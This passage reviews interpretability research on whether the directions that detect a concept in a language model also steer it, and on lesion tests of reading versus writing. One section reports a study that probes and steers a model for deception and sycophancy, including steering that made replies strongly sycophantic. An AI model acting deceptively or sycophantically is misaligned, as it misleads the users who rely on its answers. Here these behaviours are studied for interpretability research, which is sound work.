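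Park, Choe and Veitch therefore replace the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product. They choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, are perpendicular. They estimate it from the rows of the output matrix:

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

Here $\gamma$ is the row for a randomly chosen token. Under their assumptions, this inner product converts the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it, much as Haufe's covariance converts a probe into a mean difference. The two directions can therefore correspond to the same concept even if the ordinary angle between them is wide.

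The argument applies most clearly to the final vector. In earlier layers, normalisation steps depend on the ordinary length of the hidden state, so an arbitrary transformation of that state can change what the model does.

Some experimental evidence also suggests caution about comparing directions by their ordinary angles. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. In line with the two rules above, they used the map for steering directions and the transpose of the reverse map for probes. In one case, they carried a direction for not having a correct answer from Qwen3.5-9B into Gemma-3-12B. The result was 111 degrees from Gemma's own corresponding direction, but adding it still made Gemma say "I don't know" more often. On questions that Gemma had answered wrongly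 and inconsistently, the rate rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one.

Using the same direction to detect and to steer a behaviour doesn't guarantee control either. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) used one mean-difference vector both to detect and to steer empathy, which here meant giving up a task to help someone in distress. At the best layers, detection was nearly perfect in three models (an AUROC of at least 0.996, though on only 15 pairs of test texts). Steering succeeded in 65% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 62% in Phi-3-mini. Since the direction and the estimator were the same, the gap must have another cause. Part of it may be that ranking texts is easier than changing what a model writes.

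### Two studies that report nearly perpendicular directions

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking angles. It examines two behaviours of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B: whether the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers, and whether it invents answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia".

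To get a direction for output format, the researchers subtracted the output-matrix row for the code-block marker from the row for an opening brace. This direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on all 32 arithmetic questions. None of 100 random directions did this. The reported angle between the detecting and causing directions is near zero because the researchers used the same vector for both. A second format direction, which they built from hidden states, was nearly perpendicular to the first.

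For invented answers, they compared 50 questions about fake entities with 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. They then built a detection direction from the rows for cautious opening words minus the rows for confident ones, and a refusal direction from a similar pair of lists:

| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
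| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between these directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models from three families, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. In Gemma 2 2B, it was the same before and after instruction tuning. Unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so Galeone and colleagues treat the small positive value as a stable property of the models.

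The word lists alone could account for much of it. Suppose the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long. Then only words in both lists would affect the dot product. "I" is added in both lists and "The" is subtracted in both, so each contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05. "It" is added in one list and subtracted in the other, so it contributes −0.05. Dividing the total of 0.05 by the lengths of the two directions, 0.63 and 0.71, gives a cosine of 0.11. Real rows aren't perpendicular, but the same lists would push the cosine toward this value in any model.

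Galeone and colleagues also tried a detection direction that didn't depend on chosen words, the mean difference between hidden states on fake and real questions. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made refusals less common. But its cosine with the other detection direction was only 0.11, so two directions that both separate fake from real questions almost perfectly were about as far apart as detection and refusal. They conclude that there is no single detection direction, and that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

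The word-based detection direction also steered better than the paper's title suggests. On 100 questions about fake entities, adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. In a smaller test with 20 fake entities, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the detection direction and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. With a mix of the two, rotated 15 degrees from detection toward refusal, it refused 18. The differences between 16, 17 and 18 are too small to mean much. On a harder set, the mix raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, but it was compared only with no steering, so this doesn't show that the rotation helped.

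The study mostly shows a difference between concepts and between ways of building directions. "This entity doesn't exist" describes the question, while "I refuse" describes the answer, and a model could represent the first without acting on it. Llama 3.2 1B refused all the fake entities although its two directions were also far apart, so the angle between them doesn't predict whether a model acts on what it detects. To compare detection and control of a single behaviour, researchers could take the mean difference in activations between prompts that lead to refusals and prompts that lead to invented answers.

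In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a model's answers emphasise chosen values, such as social justice or technology and economics. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,255 questions about climate, they trained logistic regression probes to detect whether a question involved each of four values. To get each steering direction, they ran every question once with a persona prompt that emphasised the value and once with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference. The cosines between each probe and its matching steering direction were even smaller, at 0.01 to 0.09.

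They conclude that the directions that detect a value aren't the ones that steer it, and call the probe directions "causally inert". Their steering results on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct don't support that. A judge model compared steered with unsteered answers to 200 questions, and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value:

| Direction added | Steered answer chosen for the target value | Steered answer chosen for the other values | Difference |
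|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% | +5.8 |
| Persona contrast | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 |
| Persona contrast, overlap removed | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 |

The last column reflects rounding. The probe steered the model as well as the ordinary persona direction did. The improvement in the third row came from a correction for overlap between values. All the persona prompts seem to make the model more opinionated, so adding the direction for one value also pushes the model toward the others. The correction subtracts that shared part.

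The small cosines Pan and colleagues report also combine differences in the texts with differences in the estimators. The probe's labels describe what a question is about, while the persona direction reflects an instruction about how to answer. Even on the same labeled questions, two ways of training a classifier, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, gave directions with a cosine of only 0.80 to 0.84, or 33 to 37 degrees apart. The probe and persona directions both come from hidden states on prompts, so the angle between them doesn't compare reading with writing.

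### Changing the estimator on the same texts

To isolate the estimator's effect, researchers have to apply both formulas to the same texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. They computed mean differences and logistic regression probes. They also varied the pooling, which is how the method combines hidden states from several tokens, using the last token, the average over all relevant tokens, or a weighted average whose weights they trained along with the probe.

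To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the transcript's tokens, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means it shifted as far as it would for a transcript that contained the behaviour.

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best at detection on unfamiliar texts, and the mean difference was best at steering. On real conversations labeled for high stakes, with averaging over tokens, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and a maximum steering score of 0.32. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.737 and a steering score of 1.34. Both directions came from the same 1,500 examples per class, so this is fairly direct evidence that the estimator matters.

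The steering gap may be partly due to unequal pushes, though. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction to close the gap between the two class averages, measured along that direction. A probe at an angle to the mean difference can do this with a shorter push. In the two-number example, the mean difference would move the state by 1, while the probe would move it by only 0.74, of which 0.55 is along the mean difference. They also chose the steering layers by testing the mean difference, which probably favoured it.

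The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where the last-token mean difference detected the behaviour best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on claims about arithmetic, and the probe with trained pooling weights steered best. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final content word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference, while the trained weights could concentrate on that word. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, so the reversal may be due more to which tokens they averaged than to which formula they used.

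They also steered the model while it wrote its own replies, and a judge model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply showed the behaviour. For high stakes, the mean difference had a score of 1.34 at one strength, but the same strength raised the rating of the model's own replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, steering with the mean difference at one strength shifted the model's judgement of a transcript away from "sycophantic" (−0.92) but raised the rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42.

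A single direction, derived from one set of texts, changed the model's judgement of a transcript without changing its replies in the same way, so reading and writing differed here. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the sycophantic replies had also lost much of their coherence (rated 4.17 out of 10), each average covers only 24 replies, and the steering affected different tokens in the two tests. It is also unclear what a high-stakes reply would be, since high stakes are a property of the user's situation.

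### Moving gradually from a probe to a mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker test more than the two endpoints. They add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which gives a range of directions:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The formula corrects strongly for shared variation and gives a probe when $\lambda$ is small, and its result approaches the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. In the two-number example, the angle between the formula's direction and the mean difference is 42 degrees at $\lambda=0$, 24 degrees at $\lambda=1$ and 5 degrees at $\lambda=10$. The unit of $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average variance of a number within a class, which is 1 in the example.

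The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used 817 questions with true and false answers, and measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the true answer. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and measured how much more likely steering made words like "great" compared with words like "terrible".

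They also measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that caused the same change, so that no direction would look more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. In tests at ten depths in each model, the best steering range was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

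The directions at the probe end of the range were 63 to 76 degrees from the mean difference. Every direction used the same labeled texts, so the choice of estimator alone produced these angles. An angle of around 80 degrees in another study is therefore weak evidence of separate directions for reading and writing.

Most of the steering results make sense if the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how strong a push the limit on side effects allows. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts that the direction at $10\tau$ should have 74% of the mean difference's effect, and it did. At $\tau$ the prediction was 38% and the result 21%. Across the whole range, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. So most of the split between detection and steering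 could arise even if the model used a single direction for both, as in the two-number example.

Sentiment didn't fit as well. In all three models, an intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. This could have meant that sentiment steering needs something the mean difference lacks.

### What changed when the texts matched

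In the main sentiment experiment, the probe and the steering test used different texts. Sadeghi and Becker took the directions from the model's state at the last token of a review cut to at most 120 words. In the steering test, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they added a direction at the point where the model was about to sum up the experience in a word.

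To check whether this mattered, they computed the directions again from the steering prompts themselves, at the final "was". The steering test stayed the same. In this table, the last two columns give each direction's steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect:

| Model | Text used for the directions | Best AUROC | Direction at $\tau$ | Chosen intermediate direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
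| Llama | Review | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Llama | Steering prompt | 0.964 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | Review | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | Steering prompt | 0.941 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | Review | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Gemma | Steering prompt | 0.964 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at $\tau$ had steered almost as well as the mean difference in the original setup, but was now much weaker relative to it. In all three models and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. In Llama, though, the best direction for detecting sentiment moved from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$, so much of its distance from the mean difference had also depended on the texts.

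The mean difference itself had changed. At the end of a shortened review, the hidden state reflects the last word and the sentence's topic as well as the writer's opinion. With a limited number of reviews, some of the effect of word and topic ends up in the mean difference. Correcting for covariance removes part of it, which could be why an intermediate direction steered better. At the final "was", every text ends with the same word, and the model is about to write a word like "great" or "terrible". The mean difference there should be closer to what the steering test measures and so need less correction.

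The size of the steering effects partly supports this explanation. For small pushes, the effect grows roughly with the square root of the side effect. After adjusting for this, the mean difference from the steering prompts had about 1.7 times the effect of the mean difference from the reviews in Llama and 1.1 times in Gemma, but only 0.8 times in Qwen. Qwen was also the only model where the intermediate direction kept a clear advantage.

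The check added the closing phrase but also cut the texts from up to 120 words to 24, so it doesn't isolate the phrase's effect. A shorter text gives weaker evidence of the writer's opinion, and the best AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test the full reviews with "Overall, the experience was" added, which would separate the two changes.

For truthfulness, the match was less complete. Even after an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt was removed, the directions still came from the end of a finished answer, while steering began before the answer. In Gemma, an intermediate direction now steered 1.87 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. Changing the prompt can therefore create an apparent advantage for one direction over another, as well as remove one.

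Before this check, the sentiment advantage seemed well supported because it appeared in all three models and on reviews that Sadeghi and Becker hadn't used to choose the direction. But the mismatch between the texts was also present in all three models, so repeating the experiment on more models couldn't reveal it. The same caution applies to the cosines reported by Pan and colleagues and by Galeone and colleagues, whose directions came from texts or word lists that differed much more. It also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that tests during decode, which resemble the final use more closely, are better for choosing steering vectors.

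Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the difference between estimators remains when the text changes, and that the texts have a separate effect. They don't show a difference between reading and writing, because the model assigned probabilities to answers someone else had written in the truthfulness test and predicted only one word in the sentiment test.

They did have the models write answers in another experiment, on 4,000 factual questions. They took both directions from the last token of the prompt, where steering also began, and used them to steer the models toward saying "I don't know". On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the probe direction raised the rate of this response by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The figures were 28 and 30 in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma. The gap may have been smaller because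 the directions came from the position where steering began, but the probes chosen for this task were also closer to the mean difference, at $3\tau$ to $32\tau$.

To compare reading with writing directly, researchers could keep the estimator fixed and change only the text. They could compute one mean difference from reviews by people and another from reviews by the model, matched for length and final words, then steer with each while the model writes new reviews. They would also need to measure the angle between mean differences from two separate halves of the human reviews, to see how much the direction varies by sample. If the direction from the model's reviews differed from the human one by more than this angle and also steered better, the difference would come from the text rather than the estimator.

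## Tests that damage the model and measure reading and writing separately

None of the comparisons so far shows whether reading and writing depend on different parts of a model. Neuropsychologists have long studied the same question about the brain in patients with brain injuries. Some of these patients can no longer read but can still write, which is called pure alexia. The reverse is called pure agraphia.

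Either condition alone would prove little. If writing were simply harder than reading, mild damage to one shared system could impair writing and leave reading intact. That can't explain both conditions, because writing would have to be the harder task for some patients and reading for others. Neuropsychologists call the combined pattern a double dissociation. In a language model, it might look like this:

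| Part removed | Comprehension score | Production score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Part A | 50% | 88% |
| Part B | 89% | 45% |

Even this pattern isn't conclusive evidence of separate modules. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, cite 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by gradually damaging small neural networks that had no such modules.

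A test that damages the model also has to compare tasks, such as understanding a passage and composing one, because a damaged model still has the same hidden states for the same text whether it reads or writes it.

### The attempted tests in *Reading Without a Reader*

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to run such a test on small open models but withdrew the results. The reasons matter for anyone who measures both reading and writing from next-token probabilities.

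Each test item has a correct word and a wrong alternative. Let $a$ be the log probability of the correct word, $b$ that of the alternative, and $c$ that of whichever token the model ranks first. (For words of several tokens, these are averages.) The scores are

$$\text{comprehension}=a-b,\qquad \text{production}=a-c$$

The comprehension score is positive when the model gives the correct word a higher probability than the alternative. The production score is zero when the correct word is the most probable of all words, so that the model would write it, and negative otherwise.

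The first design used pass-or-fail versions of these scores on undamaged models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. To match pure alexia, a model would have to write the correct word but fail to prefer it to the alternative. That can't happen with one-token words, because a word that scores highest in the whole vocabulary also scores higher than the alternative. It could happen with longer words, but a fair comparison needs both words to have the same number of tokens. In a pool of 50 items, only one had words of more than one token that were also equal in length for the GPT-2 and Pythia tokenizers. Half of the double dissociation was therefore almost impossible to observe, however the models worked internally.

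Saldaña Ulloa removed one attention head, one layer's attention step or one feed-forward network at a time, and looked for parts whose removal hurt the reading score more than the writing score, or the reverse. Comparing the two kinds of damage requires a common scale. In GPT-2, the largest drop in the writing score was more than 100 times the median drop.

Suppose removing a typical part lowers comprehension by 1 and production by 1.5, while removing a critical part lowers them by 20 and 200. The gap of 180 mostly shows that the model broke, though it makes the critical part look specialised for production. Three ways of rescaling the damage had the same problem, each flagging the most destructive removals as "selective".

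Converting the damage to ranks fixed the scale but left too little room for a real effect to stand out from chance. A rank difference can't exceed 1, and the largest difference that arose by chance among several hundred parts was 0.96. Testing a few parts chosen in advance might help, because extreme values are less likely to arise by chance among a few parts than among hundreds.

### How a shared term creates a correlation

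Saldaña Ulloa then pooled all the removals and tested whether those that hurt comprehension more also hurt production more. The analysis matched removals by how much they changed the model's next-token predictions, to avoid simply comparing large removals with small ones. Damage to comprehension and damage to production rose together in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. Saldaña Ulloa rejects this result as evidence that reading and writing rely on the same parts, because both scores contain $a$.

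If a removal lowers $a$ by 2 and leaves $b$ and $c$ alone, both scores fall by exactly 2. To see how much correlation this can produce, suppose each removal changes $a$, $b$ and $c$ by independent random amounts with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta a-\Delta b,\ \Delta a-\Delta c)=\mathrm{Var}(\Delta a)=\sigma^2$$

Each score's change has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the correlation is

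$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}}=0.5$$

The two damage scores correlate at 0.5 even though the three changes are independent. The correlation would be higher if $a$ varied more than $b$ and $c$. In the actual experiment, changes in $a$ accounted for 57% of the variance in comprehension damage and 96% of the variance in production damage. If the changes were independent, those shares would give a correlation of $\sqrt{0.57\times0.96}\approx0.74$, higher than the study found. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the study used ranks and matched removals by severity, and real changes in $a$, $b$ and $c$ affect each other. Still, the shared term is easily large enough to explain the result.

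When Saldaña Ulloa removed $a$ algebraically, the correlation fell to 0.13, which was only marginal against chance. Removing $a$ by regression left no detectable correlation. These results aren't good evidence that reading and writing are separate, because they reflect only the behaviour of the wrong alternative and the top-ranked token, which can be the same token. We can learn little from that behaviour about whether the model can understand or write the correct word.

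### What remains of the paper's claim

According to the paper's subtitle, language models collapse the brain's separate reading and writing systems into "a single entangled code". Without the correlation, the support for this claim comes from comparing the input matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, with the output matrix, which turns vectors into token scores. Saldaña Ulloa calls them the reading code and the writing code.

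GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. The six Pythia models learn two separate matrices, so comparing them is informative. On an index where 0 means as different as two random matrices and 1 means identical, these models scored between 0.23 and 0.35. The matrices are clearly related, but "two codes with some overlap" would describe those scores at least as well as "a single code". In the 160-million-parameter model, the matrices' CKA, a measure of similarity, rose to 0.49 early in training and then fell to 0.21.

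The labels are also misleading, because a model uses both matrices whether it reads or writes. The comparison leaves out all the layers in between, where researchers usually look for features. Saldaña Ulloa describes the link to reading and writing in the brain as an analogy and accepts that the tests didn't rule out a dissociation, but also writes in the discussion that the models show no dissociation in their behaviour. The withdrawn tests can't support that claim.

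The paper shows that this kind of test can't separate comprehension from production when the scores for both are built from the same next-token probabilities. Whether a model has separate parts for them remains open.

### Damage that imitates aphasia

Other researchers have damaged models to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Broca's aphasia mainly affects speech production, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense and have trouble understanding others. The studies don't use these two types to test reading and writing separately, although they seem suited to it.

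In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose which parts of a mixture-of-experts model to damage by using a grammar test for Broca's aphasia and a meaning test for Wernicke's. In both tests, the model judges sentences that someone else wrote, so the damage targets two aspects of reading. But the researchers later compared the damaged models' replies with patients' speech.

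Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, came closer to measuring reading and writing separately. They fine-tuned models on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia, found the parts most involved in learning each type, and damaged up to 2% of all parts. They then gave the models a text version of a clinical test with separate scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming.

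However, they report only a combined score, which can't show whether comprehension fell while speech did not. In an ordinary model, both kinds of damage lowered the score to about the same level, and in a mixture-of-experts model the Wernicke damage lowered it faster. Reporting the four scores separately for each kind of damage would be a simple test for a double dissociation.

Roll and colleagues looked more closely at what damaged models write. In five models of about a billion parameters, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero, repeating this across layers. The models answered 20 prompts, and another language model checked the answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition.

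At least one symptom appeared in 57% of answers after damage to attention and 59% after damage to feed-forward networks, but the mix of symptoms differed, with feed-forward damage leading more often to vague or off-topic text. Problems with meaning and grammar came mostly from damage in the first half of the model, while false starts and similar problems were most common when the damage was about 60% of the way through.

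Damaging layers beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. This is surprising because Arad and colleagues found most output features in the last third of their models. Both results could be right if each late feature affects only a few words, since losing some of these features might change the wording without causing a symptom. Other layers may also compensate for damage to a single matrix. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging one layer caused no detectable symptoms.

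The 20 prompts include both comprehension questions and requests for longer text. The published analysis counts symptoms in the answers to both, but a fluent wrong answer might show no symptoms. Scoring the comprehension answers for accuracy would measure reading separately, so the same dataset could support a better test.

### Asymmetries in undamaged models

Another approach leaves the model intact and tests whether its behaviour differs between production and interpretation. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, used sentences such as "John infuriated Bill". The production task is to say whom the next sentence will mention first. The interpretation task is to say whom "He" refers to when the next sentence begins with "He". People choose the subject, John, more often in the interpretation task, by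 about 17 percentage points with verbs like "infuriate" and about 35 with verbs like "praise".

Four chat models reproduced this difference only some of the time. Llama 3.3 70B came close when asked yes-or-no questions, with differences of 21 and 31 points. Qwen2.5 32B didn't show the human pattern with any of the four types of prompt. Lam and colleagues conclude that the result depends heavily on the model's size and the wording of the prompt.

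Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model uses different features for the two tasks. Suppose a writer is equally likely to mention John or Bill next, but uses "he" for John 80% of the time and for Bill 40% of the time, otherwise repeating the name. John is the next person mentioned 50% of the time. But once "He" appears, the chance that it means John is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}\approx 67\%$$

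The same probabilities give 50% in one task and 67% in the other, because the pronoun is extra evidence. The interpretation task is also a poor example of pure reading, since people in the original experiments still had to continue the sentence.

Formal grammars also show that producing and analysing strings can differ greatly even when both use the same rules. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings belong to a language, and *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) surveys how the two tasks differ. Producing a string by applying the rules at random takes time proportional to the number of steps. For a common class of grammars, a standard method of analysing a string takes time that grows with the cube of the string's length.

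Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, avoided some of these problems by keeping the text fixed. Llama-3.1-8B wrote poems of up to 100 tokens about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The researchers then fed each poem back after a different prompt, either another request to write a poem or a request to rate one, and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. Across 12 pairings of prompts, the average change ranged from 0.028 to 0.040 when the new prompt asked for a rating and was at most 0.024 when it asked for a poem. On average, the change was about 1.8 times as large with a rating prompt, and it was 1.5 to 2.1 times as large in four other models.

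The tokens and their author are the same in every condition, and the model reads the poem in both comparisons. Only the prompt differs, so the experiment shows that context affects predictions, as expected for any language model. It doesn't compare the features active in reading with those active in writing. The effect is also small in one sense, because token probabilities under the two kinds of prompt correlated at 0.97 to 0.98.

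The change was largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the poem went on. This is probably because a poem's opening words are less expected after a request to rate a poem than after a request to write one. After a few lines, the poem itself is better evidence of what comes next than the request is. G. found a similar narrowing when a model read a pirate's reply under a generic prompt. Marklová and colleagues could test this explanation by asking the model to copy or translate a poem, which is a writing task but also refers to an existing poem.

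### What a sound damage test would need

One of Saldaña Ulloa's two suggestions is to have the model write several tokens and score the result against a reference. For example, researchers could ask for a short paragraph that includes five given facts and count how many appear. They would measure comprehension separately, such as by accuracy on questions about a passage, so the reading and writing scores would no longer depend on the same log probability.

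The reading and writing tests could also overlap because the model has to write its answers to the comprehension questions. A part that it needs for any output would then look important for both tasks. Single-letter answers would reduce this problem, and control questions in the same format that don't depend on a passage would show how much of it remains. Removing random parts of similar size and testing several levels of damage would help rule out that one task is simply more fragile. Researchers should also try replacing a part's output with its average instead of zero.

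The other suggestion is to train a model with separate pathways for reading and writing as a positive control. Researchers could add two small sets of weights to a model, then train and use one only for comprehension tasks and the other only for writing tasks. Removing either set should harm only the tasks it was trained for. If the test missed this separation, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would not be evidence that none exists.

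Encoder-decoder models would still need the same behavioural test as any other model, even though they process the input in one stack of layers and write the output in another. Saldaña Ulloa measured how differently the two stacks represented the same text in four such models. Shuffling the tokens within each sentence changed the difference by only 0.02 on average, so the measure seems to reflect how the stacks are built rather than what they do with language.

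To test whether reading and writing use the same features, researchers would have to remove features instead of whole layers. They could remove the Golden Gate Bridge feature, then ask the model questions about a passage on the bridge and have it write its own paragraph about the bridge. They could also limit the removal to certain tokens, as Shao and colleagues did when they removed directions only while the model was generating text. If the model failed the questions only when the feature was missing from the passage's tokens, and wrote badly about the bridge only when it was missing from the paragraph's tokens, then the model would need the same feature for both reading and writing.
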